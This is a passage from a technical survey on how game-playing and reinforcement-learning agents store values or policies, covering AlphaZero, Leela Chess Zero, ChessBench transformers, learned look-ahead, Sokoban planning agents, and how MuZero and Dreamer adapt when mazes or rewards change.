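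The first sum is the average value of a move chosen according to y. The second, known as the KL divergence, measures how far y is from the policy head's current probabilities p. The best y therefore balances choosing good moves against staying close to p. The weight λ is roughly c/√N(s), so p matters less as the number of simulations grows. PUCT always selects the move for which an extra visit would raise the objective fastest.

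The exact solution is

y(a) = λ p(a|s) / (α − Q(s,a))

with α set so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the example with moves A and B, 800 simulations make λ about 0.035 and α about 0.308. This gives B a probability of 0.2 × 0.035/(0.308 − 0.3), or about 86% before rounding, which is where the visit share above comes from.

Training the policy head on visit counts is therefore a way to improve the policy in limited steps. Some reinforcement-learning methods without planning update their policies in much the same way, but estimate Q from experience rather than search. So the form of the finished policy doesn't show whether it was trained using a planner.

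The limited steps also affect what we can learn about values from the policy head. Suppose the network copies the 14% and 86% perfectly and then searches the same position again with no noise. The probability of B will have gone from 20% to 86% to about 98% in two rounds, although the values of the moves are still 0.1 and 0.3. Under the softmax rule with a fixed temperature, we could calculate the difference in value from the probabilities. With AlphaZero, we would also need to know how many rounds of training it had been through, and with how many simulations.

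Visit counts are a poor target when there are few simulations. A search with five simulations and 18 possible actions leaves most actions untried, and a good move it finds on the last simulation gets only one visit. Grill and colleagues replaced the visit counts with the exact solution in a version of MuZero and tested it on the video game Ms. Pac-Man. With five simulations per move, the program learned faster and scored higher, and most of the gain came from changing what the policy head copied. With 50 simulations, changing the policy head's target made no noticeable difference, though using the exact solution inside the search still helped a little.

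### How well each head plays alone

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, entered AlphaZero in a chess tournament in three forms: the policy head alone, the value head alone, and both heads with a search of 400 simulations. They did the same with Leela Chess Zero, a newer engine built on AlphaZero's design. The Elo ratings were:

| Engine | Policy head alone | Value head alone | Both, with 400 simulations |
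|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

The value head was stronger than the policy head in both engines, by 215 points in AlphaZero and 126 in Leela. The difference was larger on chess puzzles, where a program had to find the whole sequence of correct moves. AlphaZero's policy head solved 56.1% of them and its value head solved 82.0%.

This doesn't show that values are better to store than policies, because playing from the value head involves a one-step search with a perfect model, while playing from the policy head involves no search. A policy head needs one evaluation of the current position. To play from the value head, the program has to use the rules to look one move ahead, as any agent with only state values must, and pick the position that is worst for the opponent. A chess position has about 30 legal moves on average, so this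 takes about 30 evaluations. Ruoss and colleagues trained their own networks for a more controlled comparison of what to store.

They also warn that differences in training make it hard to compare engines. Comparing the policy and value heads within one engine avoids most of that problem, since both learned from the same games.

The full search was much stronger than either of AlphaZero's heads, by 478 points over the value head and 693 over the policy head, even though the policy head was trained entirely to copy searches twice as large. But chess may depend more than most tasks on search when choosing a move. Hamrick and colleagues compared the full MuZero program, which searched during both training and testing, with versions that searched only during training. They used eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and Go on a nine-by-nine board, and concluded that planning contributed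 most during learning, by supplying better targets and experience to learn from.

### Learning the values without tree search

If the value head learns only from results, it might not need a tree search. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, trained a network with a value head and no policy head. For each position it met in self-play, their program tried every legal move, evaluated the resulting positions with the current network, and used the best of those values as the target. This is value iteration with a network in place of a table. 70% of the time, the program played the move it rated best, and otherwise it played a random one. As in AlphaZero, the only information about the goal came from the scores of finished games, but here it spread backwards from each position to the one before it.

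They compared this program with their own version of AlphaZero on Connect Four and 7x7 Hex. Perfect solvers exist for both games, so they could check each stored value against the true one instead of relying on ratings. The value-only program's estimates were more accurate in both games, even when AlphaZero trained with 512 simulations per move. Training can become unstable when a network learns from its own estimates, but none of the value-only program's 20 training runs in either game did.

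The targets probably explain part of the difference. AlphaZero's z is the result of one game, including any later mistakes and exploratory moves, so a winning position gets a target of −1 if the player goes on to lose. The value-only program always assumes the best next move, so its targets are closer to the result with perfect play, which is what the solvers measure.

The value-only program, looking one move ahead, played AlphaZero with 512 simulations, scoring +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It was slightly weaker on Connect Four, averaging −0.09, and clearly stronger on Hex, averaging 0.38. It used at most 7 network evaluations per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex.

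Boige and colleagues then tested the stored values separately from the way the programs chose their moves. They kept AlphaZero's search, policy head and number of simulations, and replaced only its value head with the one from the value-only program. The combination made fewer errors against the perfect solvers in both games, at every search size they tried. This is good evidence that the value-only program's values were better.

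The results were less favourable on Othello and nine-by-nine Go, which are too large for a perfect solver. Boige and colleagues tested the value-only program against MiniZero, a published AlphaZero-style program, running 200 simulations per move. The value-only program improved steadily but remained weaker than MiniZero. It evaluates each legal move once, and can't spend more time on the promising ones as a tree search does. But MiniZero played better in both games when its search used the value-only program's values. Boige and colleagues have not tested the method on chess or full-size Go.

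## Chess networks that play without search

Comparing AlphaZero's two heads doesn't show which kind of store is best for distilling a planner, because only the policy head learned from search. Ruoss and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training the same network to copy the action values, state values or best moves of one planner, the chess engine Stockfish 16. The network was a transformer, the type behind most language models, with 9 million parameters (adjustable weights).

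### One planner, three targets

The ChessBench dataset comes from 10 million games that people played on the website Lichess. Stockfish evaluated each position for 50 milliseconds and each legal move for another 50, producing about 530 million state values and 15.3 billion action values. Computing the action values alone would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. Each value is an estimated percentage chance of winning, and the best move in a position is the one with the highest action value.

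The action-value network takes a position and a move and outputs a win percentage, so the program scores every legal move and plays the highest-scoring one. The state-value network takes only a position, so the program has to look one move ahead, as it does with AlphaZero's value head. The best-move network outputs a probability for every move, and the program plays the most probable one.

For the comparison, Ruoss and colleagues trained on 1 million of the games and tested on 1,000 puzzles. They also had the networks play each other, and measured Elo ratings relative to the best-move network:

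| What the network copied | Puzzles solved | Chose Stockfish's best move | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | 83.3% | 63.0% | +492 | +252 |
| State values | 77.5% | 58.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best moves | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

Networks trained on action values did better in the first three columns of results, but they also had more training data. Each position has one state value and one best move, but an action value for every legal move. The million games therefore supplied about 1.6 billion action values and only 55 million each of state values and best moves.

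Ruoss and colleagues therefore trained all three networks again on 40 million labels each, which gave the ratings in the last column. The action-value network no longer led the state-value network, since the 12-point difference between them is within the margin of error. Both still beat the best-move network by about 250 points, even though its labels took the most planning. Stockfish had to evaluate every legal move to find each one.

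Their explanation is that a best-move label records only which move came first, so the network can't learn from it which mistakes are trivial and which lose the game. They suspect that training on probabilities for all the moves would close most of the gap, but they didn't test this. The Hex experiment by Anthony and colleagues supports the idea, though copying visit proportions instead of the chosen move gained only about 50 points there.

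Looking one move ahead can't explain the whole gap either. The state-value network benefits from evaluating the position after each move, but the action-value network was just as strong without receiving that position as input. The extra computation may still have helped, since both value networks ran about 30 times per move played and the best-move network ran only once.

### Won games that the network fails to finish

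Ruoss and colleagues trained their largest network, with 270 million parameters, on the action values from all 10 million games. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. In a tournament between chess programs, it was rated 2299, compared with 2711 for the version of Stockfish that labelled its data.

Ruoss and colleagues' networks sometimes failed to win from overwhelmingly winning positions. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a score, and the researchers recorded every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning. A mate in three and a mate in five therefore have the same value. In one game against a person, the 9-million-parameter network could have forced mate in three but played a move that led to mate in five.

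That move was still winning, but the network chooses afresh on every turn, with no record of the plan it was following, so it can switch from one winning plan to another and make no progress. The longer the game lasts, the more chances there are for a mistake. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by letting Stockfish choose the move when the network's top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish agreed that they were winning.

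Stockfish's output distinguished faster mates from slower ones, but converting it into labels removed that distinction. Training on best moves wouldn't have preserved it, because those labels were derived from the same values, with ties broken arbitrarily. A discount factor would have preserved it. With γ = 0.99 per move, a mate in three is worth 97.0% and a mate in five 95.1%. But the stored number would then no longer be the chance of winning, and the network would choose a 98.5% chance of mate in three, worth 95.6%, over a certain mate in five.

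Stored values can also work less well in unfamiliar positions, even when the goal stays the same. In Fischer random chess, the pieces on the back rank start in a shuffled order, but the aim is still checkmate. The 9-million-parameter network's rating against other programs was 2054 in ordinary chess and 1539 in this version.

### Looking ahead inside a single evaluation

Ruoss and colleagues rule out memorization as an explanation for their networks' strength because only about 1% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. The networks must work out answers to the rest. They might do this by applying rules of thumb to the current board, or they might have learned to consider future moves internally.

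In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for representations of future moves inside the policy network of Leela Chess Zero. The version they studied was a distilled planner, because Leela's developers had trained it on the results of searches by an earlier model. It has 15 layers and a separate set of internal numbers, or activations, for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what the network has computed about a particular square.

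The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4, where the rook will move next.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the board, such as removing a pawn, that spoiled the solution. They ran the network on both boards and copied the activations for a single square from the altered board into the run on the original one. Doing this for the square of White's second move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing it for the most sensitive unrelated square lowered them by only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

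They also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the player's second move back to the square of the first. The head has 4,096 connections between squares. Cutting only the one from the second move's square to the first's lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Cutting the other 4,095 together had a much smaller effect. Finally, they trained a simple classifier to predict the player's second move from the network's activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same method on a network with random weights.

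This is strong evidence that Leela's network uses information about future moves in these puzzles. It is weaker evidence that the network does so in ordinary positions, because Jenner and colleagues selected hard puzzles that Leela could solve. They also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares alternatives, as a search does.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested a network on 609 puzzles with two good first moves. Disrupting the information about the follow-up to one first move often made the network more likely to choose the other first move, as we would expect if it were weighing the two lines. Cruz also found signs of the player's third move and faint signs of the fourth. The opponent's replies had no significant direct effect in any group of puzzles, which would be odd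 for a full search, although the replies were often obvious.

Cruz concludes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues found mattered more in puzzles that ended in checkmate, and Cruz suggests the network has mechanisms specific to checkmate. If so, its look-ahead might not carry over to a game with a different aim. Cruz leaves tests with modified rules to future work.

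### When the final layers override the solution

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that Leela's network often ranks the right move first partway through its computation but then outputs a different one. They applied the policy head to the activations after each layer, which shows the move the network would output if the later layers added nothing. In one puzzle, the winning move, a rook sacrifice, had a probability of 88% after one of the middle layers but only 12% in the final output, where a safer rook move ranked first.

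They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved, using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues. The signs of look-ahead appeared in both groups. A classifier could read the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy in the forgotten puzzles and 90% in the solved ones.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the forgetting to a learned preference for safe play in the late layers. In a general set of puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. To test the explanation, they shifted the activations near the end of the network so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. With the same change, it solved 519 puzzles in the general set of 10,000 that it had missed before, but missed 129 that it had solved.

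The experiment shows that a bias towards safety contributes to the errors. It is less clear whether look-ahead had found all the solutions. Sandmann and colleagues took puzzles in which the network showed signs of look-ahead and ranked the right move first just before the last layer, then cut the connection that Jenner and colleagues had identified. The right move lost first place in only 29.9% of them. They consider this a lower bound on the share that depended on look-ahead, because the information can travel by other routes, but rules of thumb may have been enough for some of the rest. In normal play, the last layer helps far more than it hurts. Without it, the network's rating drops from 2268 to 1670.

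When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of the visits on average, so the training target was sound. The network failed to reproduce the search's answer in these positions, probably because they are unlike most of its training data.

The policy and value heads agree when both evaluate the original position. The value head gives an average win probability of 21.6% in forgotten puzzles and 63.0% in solved ones. After the correct move, its estimate for the forgotten puzzles rises to 75.6%. In 97.0% of them, it gives a higher win probability after the correct move than after the policy head's choice. But in this comparison the value head evaluates the board after the sacrifice, while the policy head has to choose a move before it.

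Sandmann and colleagues used the Bellman equation to check how closely the value and policy heads match. They averaged the value head's win probabilities after every legal move, weighting each by the policy head's probability for that move. For the forgotten puzzles, the result was 23.0%, close to the value head's direct estimate of 21.6%. More than half of the 23.0% came from the correct move, to which the policy head gave an average probability of 16.9%. The low estimate therefore fits a player who usually misses the win. It is probably too low for the games the value head learned from, because both players in those games searched and would usually have found the right move.

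So the network can miss a win that a single step of search with its own value head would find. This may partly explain why Leela's value head, which plays by looking one move ahead, was stronger than its policy head when each played alone.

### Planning without a planner to copy

Networks can also learn to plan without a planner to copy. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had learned from rewards alone, without search or a supplied model of the game.

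Bush and colleagues could read from the agent's activations which way it would later push a box off each square. Making the agent wait five steps before moving made these internal plans more accurate. When the researchers edited the plan to favour a longer route, the agent took that route in 56% to 99% of trials, depending on the layer and whether the route was for a box or the agent itself.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the method used by a similar network. The network extends possible paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative activations that spread back along a path and erase it. When two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the other. The weights that extend the paths encode how each push changes a box's position, so they form part of a transition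 model.

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activations along a path to action values, but the activations don't reflect the path's length, even though the training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step. The agent still tends to take short routes, because a short path connects a box to a target sooner and then suppresses competing paths. Its preference for short routes therefore comes from how the planning process works, not from the stored values.

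They argue that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal planning. The experiments on the two Sokoban agents mostly changed the route to a target, so it remains unclear whether the same planning would work for a different goal. Other researchers have tried to change the goal itself inside a maze-solving network.

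## Changing the maze or the reward after training: AlphaZero, MuZero and Dreamer

An agent that searches when it acts should cope better with change than one that uses its network without searching, as the two-step search in the decision tree did. But most real searches stop before the end and rely on stored values for the rest. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, tested how much those values matter by training AlphaZero-style agents in one maze and running them in another.

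### Moving the gaps in the walls

The maze is an 8×8 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the bottom right. Between the two corners are two horizontal walls, each with one gap. One group of agents trained with the first gap on the left and the second on the right. Another group trained with the gaps the other way round, which makes the route longer.

After training, Tamassia and Böhmer moved one or both gaps and left the goal where it was. They gave the search the new maze, so it simulated every move correctly. Only the network's policy and value heads still reflected the old maze. Walking into a wall leaves the agent in place and uses up a step, with no other penalty. The agent scores 0.95ᵗ if it reaches the goal in t steps, and 0 if it hasn't reached it after 100.

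Standard AlphaZero did badly when both gaps switched sides, which inverted the route. Its score barely improved even with a fairly large number of simulations per move.

The policy head is a likely cause of the failure because it directs the search along the old route. Tamassia and Böhmer tested a version that ignored it and chose which moves to explore using only their values and visit counts. This helped in some mazes, such as when an agent trained on the left-right maze was tested in one where a single gap had moved. But it still scored far below the planner they went on to build. Without the policy head, the search spreads its simulations over all four directions and can't look as far ahead. It also continues to use the value head to evaluate the squares where its simulations stop.

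Suppose the agent is standing at a gap that has since been closed, and the value head still gives this square a value of 0.6 because the goal was once close by. When the search simulates a step through the gap, the model correctly predicts that the agent won't move, so the search gets the same 0.6, discounted by 5% to 0.57. Only this discount lowers the value of the blocked move. If the first step of the real way round has a value of 0.4, the search has to simulate eight failed steps in a row before the blocked move looks worse than the detour, since 0.6 × 0.95⁸ is just under 0.4. In practice it needs more than eight, because it averages the result with the higher values from earlier simulations.

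More exploration spreads the simulations over more paths, so few of them go deep enough to correct a wrong value. When Tamassia and Böhmer tuned standard AlphaZero for the changed mazes, the lowest settings of the exploration constant, 0 and 0.1, worked best.

### Searching deeper and blocking loops

Their own planner, Extra-Deep Planning, uses the same trained network but changes the search in three ways:

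- It sets the exploration constant to zero, so each simulation follows the moves with the highest average value and the tree grows deep instead of wide. This also removes the policy head's influence on the search.
- It keeps the relevant part of the tree after each real move instead of starting again from nothing.
- It blocks loops. If a simulated move leads to a state that is already on the current path, the planner deletes that move from the tree. Walking into a wall is the shortest possible loop.

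This planner reached optimal performance in every maze they tested, and it solved the inverted ones with only a small number of simulations.

Tamassia and Böhmer then removed one change at a time and retested the planner on the inverted mazes. Restoring exploration lowered the planner's score with few simulations but had less effect with many. Discarding the tree after each move lowered the score more, though this effect also shrank with more simulations. Allowing loops brought the score close to zero regardless of the number of simulations.

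To see where the simulations went, they also built an unusually large tree of 512 nodes from one square of an inverted maze. With loops allowed, the search kept heading for the right-hand corner and never got past the wall. With loops blocked, it spread through the maze, reached the goal many times and concentrated on the route there.

The agent in these experiments had a correct model, and its goal had not moved. It failed because its stored values overrated the squares on the old route. Blocking loops stopped the search from repeatedly using those values at the same square, but didn't correct them.

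Tamassia and Böhmer assume that the environment is deterministic and fully observable. In Tamassia's thesis, *Change of Plans!* (2025), Extra-Deep Planning did no better than standard AlphaZero on a 16×16 grid with a narrow passage until it had the largest number of simulations tested.

Another of Tamassia's planners solved that grid by looking for outdated values directly. When the only reward is at the goal, the value of a square should equal the discounted value of the next square on the best route, by the Bellman equation. If the discounted value falls along a simulated path by more than a set tolerance, such as 1%, something on the path has probably changed, and the planner subtracts a penalty from the value at that point. But this planner scored zero when the left-right maze became a right-left one. Only Extra-Deep Planning scored above zero on that test.

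### Lowering a reward at one end

The maze experiments changed the transitions and gave the planner the new ones. The Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test changes a reward instead, and the agent must discover the change itself. *The LoCA Regret* modelled the test on experiments that neuroscientists use to distinguish planning from habit in animals and people.

The agent first learns a world with a reward at each end. End A pays 4 and end B pays 2, so from most places it should head for A. Then the reward at A drops to 1. The agent now trains only in a small zone around A, which it can't leave, so it sees the new reward but not the rest of the world. Outside the zone, the best policy is now to head for B. In the version from *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, an agent passes if it performs almost optimally from starting points throughout the world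 while its training is still confined to the zone.

The same researchers ran three simple planners on a grid of 25 by 4 squares. Each learned a model of the grid and stored a value for every square. All three learned the original task about equally well, but only one of them adapted:

| What the model predicts | Which value the planner updates at each step | After the reward at A fell |
|---|---|---|
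| One step ahead | A random square's | Went to B |
| One step ahead | The current square's | Mostly moved back and forth |
| Two steps ahead | A random square's | Mostly moved back and forth |

The two planners that failed did worse than Sarsa(λ), which learns without a model. Sarsa(λ) kept going to A and collected a reward of 1 each time, while the failed planners usually collected nothing.

### Values that stay out of date

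A corridor shows how a planner can get stuck between the two ends. The squares are numbered by their distance from A, the zone consists of squares 1 and 2, and γ is 0.97, as in the grid experiments. When the reward at A was 4, the values of squares 1 to 5 were 4, 3.88, 3.76, 3.65 and 3.54. After training in the zone, the values of squares 1 and 2 have fallen to 1 and 0.97. If the planner updates only the current square, the values outside the zone have not changed.

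At square 3, the agent looks one step ahead. Entering the zone is worth 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.94, and turning back to square 4 is worth 0.97 × 3.65 ≈ 3.54, so it turns back. At square 4, moving to square 3 is worth 3.65 and moving to square 5 is worth 3.43, so it returns to square 3. The researchers freeze learning while they measure performance, so it goes back and forth until time runs out.

The planner that updates random squares starts with the same stale values but keeps recalculating them. Squares 3 and 4 now each get their value from a neighbour's stale value, and every recalculation takes off another 3%. In a corridor 25 squares long, the trip from square 3 to B is worth about 1.09, and the stale values fall below that after a few dozen updates. With 50,000 steps of training in the zone and 100 squares on the grid, this planner updates each square about 500 times.

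This is the same slow discounting as in AlphaZero's simulated bumps. In both agents, stale values kept each other high. The random updates continued long enough to lower them, but AlphaZero had to do so within the simulations for a few moves.

### Predictions that assume the old policy

The two-step planner also updates random squares, but its model has a different fault. It predicts where the agent will be after two moves, given a square and the first move. The second move isn't an input, so the prediction reflects what the agent usually did next during training, which was to head for A.

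If the agent steps towards B from square 10, it reaches square 11, and the old policy then brings it back to 10. So the model predicts that setting off for B returns the agent to where it started. Updating the values more often can't help, because for almost every square in the corridor, the model contains no two consecutive steps towards B.

The predictive map failed in the decision tree for the same reason when a new reward appeared at an outcome the old policy never visited. A two-step prediction is a small piece of such a map. It corresponds to the P² term in the formula for M, except that it leaves the first action open.

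The further ahead a model predicts, the more closely it is tied to the old policy. *The LoCA Regret* measures failure by counting training steps, each weighted by how often the agent still doesn't reach B in time. A one-step model scored 1,680, a two-step model 24,870 and a five-step model 34,770. A planner that fully recalculated its values scored 0; the one-step model scored higher because it updated only the current square. When the agents learned the new task from scratch, the order was reversed and the five-step model learned fastest, so comparing only learning speed would have favored the model that adapted worst.

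### MuZero's old answers

*The LoCA Regret* also tested MuZero, which searches with a learned model, on a version of Mountain Car. In this task, a cart with a weak engine has to rock its way up a hill. End A was the top of the hill and end B was the bottom, where the cart had to come almost to a stop. A good planner should score 0. MuZero's best score was 2,240, clearly better than the 7,300 scored by Sarsa(λ), which has no model. Doubling MuZero's simulations from 50 to 100 per move made little difference.

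*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* attributes part of the problem to the way MuZero trains its value head. Each time MuZero searches a position, it saves the resulting value in a replay buffer (a store of past experience) and later uses that value as a training target. While the agent is confined to the zone, it never searches the positions outside, so their saved targets date from when A's reward was 4. MuZero therefore keeps training its value head on outdated targets for those positions.

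MuZero also introduced "reanalyse", which reruns the search on old positions with the latest network. This should refresh the training targets, but each new search can carry the effect of a changed maze or reward back only as many steps as it looks ahead.

The learned model is a further problem. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained MuZero agents on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout, then used the learned models to predict the rewards that various policies would earn. The predictions got worse the more a policy differed from the one that had collected the training data, and a changed reward calls for a policy that differs in this way.

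He and colleagues also found that the policy head partly makes up for this weakness, because it steers the search towards moves that the model predicts well. Ignoring the policy head helped AlphaZero, which searches with a perfect model, in some of the changed mazes, but it could make MuZero perform worse.

### PlaNet and DreamerV2: a reward that won't update

PlaNet and Dreamer are agents that learn a model of the world from camera images. PlaNet searches over sequences of actions each time it acts and has no value function. Dreamer instead uses its model to simulate runs and trains two networks on them: a critic, which estimates value, and an actor, which chooses actions and is therefore a distilled policy.

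*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* reports that both PlaNet and DreamerV2, the second version of Dreamer, failed the LoCA test. The task was to move the tip of a simulated two-part arm onto one of two targets and hold it there. PlaNet should have passed if out-of-date values were the only obstacle.

The fault was in their world models, which both agents train on a large replay buffer. After the change, the buffer still held many old experiences of A giving a reward of 4. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran et al., 2023) found that DreamerV2 then predicted a reward of about 2.5 at A, where the true reward was 1. Since B gave only 2, even a perfect planner using this model would go to A.

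Emptying the buffer when the reward changed didn't help. DreamerV2 then learned the correct reward at A, but its predictions for the rest of the world became completely wrong because it no longer had experience from there to train on, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

In the decision tree, an agent with a separate list of rewards could overwrite a single entry. DreamerV2 also predicts rewards separately, but it uses a neural network, and training that network on one place can change its predictions for other places.

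### Forgetting only the nearby past

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues solved this by changing which old experience is deleted. An ordinary buffer deletes its oldest entry when it is full. Theirs deletes the oldest entry in the new entry's neighbourhood once that neighbourhood has enough entries. New experience near A therefore replaces old experience near A, while the experience of B remains.

A network trained early on to place states close together if one action leads from one to the other determined what counted as a neighbourhood. With this buffer, PlaNet and DreamerV2 both passed the test with the arm, and DreamerV2's predicted reward at A dropped to about 1. A version of Dyna-Q with neural networks also passed on a small grid and on Mountain Car. In Mountain Car, it kept about 30,000 experiences, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer.

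Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, sped up adaptation by dividing up the model as well. Their agent sorts states into groups with similar rewards and gives each group its own reward predictor. When it detects a reward that doesn't fit, it discards the old data for that group and retrains only that predictor. This also worked when the rewards were noisy and when the ground near A became slippery at the same time. The agent always settled on three groups (A, B and everywhere else), which suits this test very well, but adapting would be harder in a world whose rewards don't divide so neatly.

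These repairs show that a distilled policy can adapt to a changed reward through further training. By training on imagined runs, DreamerV2's actor learned to go to B from places that the agent had not revisited since the change. The simulated agents of Russek and colleagues similarly corrected their predictive maps by replaying remembered steps. If DreamerV2's actor had stopped training when the reward fell, it would have kept going to A, however accurate the reward predictor became.

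The tests were also small. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues point out that the arm needed only about 25 actions to reach a target, that exploration was easy, and that only rewards changed. If the layout changed too, the agent would have to relearn which states are neighbours.

### DreamerV3 and the work of 2026

Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, tested DreamerV3 after other kinds of change, training it to make a simulated figure walk and then doubling gravity or halving the strength of the motors. An agent that kept its whole buffer of past experiences and went on training never recovered. Between 30,000 and 90,000 frames after the change, its average score was 256 with doubled gravity and 173 with weak motors. An agent that discarded all but its latest 10,000 experiences averaged 459 and 467.

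Discarding old data doesn't always help. When Yang raised gravity by only 50%, the agent that kept all its data recovered to about 900, roughly its old score, while the one that discarded old data levelled off at about 716. Gravity affects the walker everywhere, so old experience goes out of date all at once, but in the LoCA test, discarding old data would erase what the agent knows about B. Yang's experiments used one task and three runs per condition, and the reward for walking never changed.

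Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, found that DreamerV3's actor can forget an earlier task even when its world model doesn't, a problem that a better world model wouldn't fix. DreamerV3 learned four small grid tasks one after another, and its replay buffer kept every experience. In all three runs, its score on the second task ended below the pass mark of 0.6, at 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25. Yet its reward predictor still distinguished success from failure in that task as well as before, and its critic still gave the task's states high values.

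Nijjer then froze the world model and tried to reteach the actor the lost task using only imagined runs. Dreamer's usual training method failed in all three cases, but teaching the actor to imitate the best quarter of its imagined runs succeeded in all three, within 7,500 updates. The agent still had the knowledge it needed to choose well, but the usual method failed to turn it into a policy. These experiments tested memory for old tasks, not adaptation to a new reward, but they suggest that correcting the reward predictor may not be enough to change what the agent does.

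Much of the other work on DreamerV3 concerns robots whose bodies or surroundings change while the task stays the same. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) reports that a model car needed about 40,000 steps to adapt from simulation to the real world, and about 10,000 to adapt to a single change in how it drove. The paper leaves changes of reward to future work. A review from October 2026, *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, concludes that evaluations of Dreamer and similar systems don't show that these systems can keep revising what they have learned as the world changes.

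Some designs keep the reward fixed. In *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026), DreamerV3 learns to predict rewards in simulation, and after deployment the robot updates only its dynamics model. A damaged robot can then relearn how to move using the old reward predictor, without anyone scoring its attempts. But if the operators changed the task, the robot would keep adapting its movements to the old one, because the procedure doesn't update the reward predictor.

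## Agents that store predictions of outcomes: game engines and successor features

AlphaZero's value head gives a certain draw the same value as an even chance of winning or losing, and Leela Chess Zero's did too until July 2019. Since then, Leela's networks have predicted the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately, according to *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) by Lc0, the project that develops Leela. In one sample output, the chances are 39.5%, 32.4% and 28.1%. The program combines them into a score only when it searches, so a user can change what a draw is worth without retraining the network.

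### Making a draw worth nothing

Some tournaments break ties with an Armageddon game, in which a draw counts as a win for Black, so it is worth nothing to White instead of half a win. Suppose White can choose between a quiet line, with a 0.3 chance of a win, 0.6 of a draw and 0.1 of a loss, and a sharp line, with chances of 0.45, 0.2 and 0.35.

| Worth of a draw | Quiet line | Sharp line |
|---|---|---|
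| Half a win | 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.60 | 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55 |
| Nothing | 0.30 | 0.45 |

White should play the quiet line under normal scoring and the sharp line in Armageddon. The sharp line is better when a draw is worth less than 0.375 of a win.

Leela's DrawScore setting determines how much a draw is worth. Lc0's *Engine parameters* lists it as 0 for normal chess and −1, the same as a loss, for Armageddon.

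Changing DrawScore does not change the network. The policy head learned to copy searches that counted a draw as half a win, so it still steers the new search towards quiet lines. The predicted chances are also out of date, because they describe games between players who were content to draw. In a level endgame, White would normally repeat moves and take the half point. In Armageddon, White would play on, winning some games and losing others, so the true chances for the quiet line might be 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. The predictive map in the decision tree was wrong for the same reason, because it was computed as if later choices would stay the same.

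A long search can make up for some of this. Lc0 (2023) warns that its scoring settings don't affect the policy head, and advises users to search at least 10,000 positions. That is more than 12 times the number of simulations AlphaZero ran per move in training.

The Lc0 developers introduced DrawScore in March 2020 but were disappointed that it had little effect on which openings Leela played. The old policy head may have been the cause, but the developers also note that White has very little chance of beating a strong engine from the starting position, whatever the scoring. They also trained a network only on Armageddon games.

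Members of a computer-chess forum argued about this in 2019, in the thread *opposite castling armageddon*. Kai Laskos called Leela "pathologically more specialized" than engines with hand-written evaluations and thought it would need retraining almost from scratch. Another member, Michel, suspected that an engine could play correctly under the new scoring if it could estimate the probability of a draw, but conceded that with Leela "there is also the policy head to consider".

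Lc0's games at piece odds, in which it starts without one of its pieces, show more clearly what retraining adds. For these games, Lc0 used a setting called contempt, which adjusts the predicted chances to allow for a weaker opponent. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (Lc0, 2024) reports that the ordinary networks played worse as more material was missing. Without a bishop, they neglected weaknesses in their pawns, as if the bishop were still there. The Lc0 project then trained a network further on games that the search with contempt played at knight odds against an engine imitating strong human players. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that the new network won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman.

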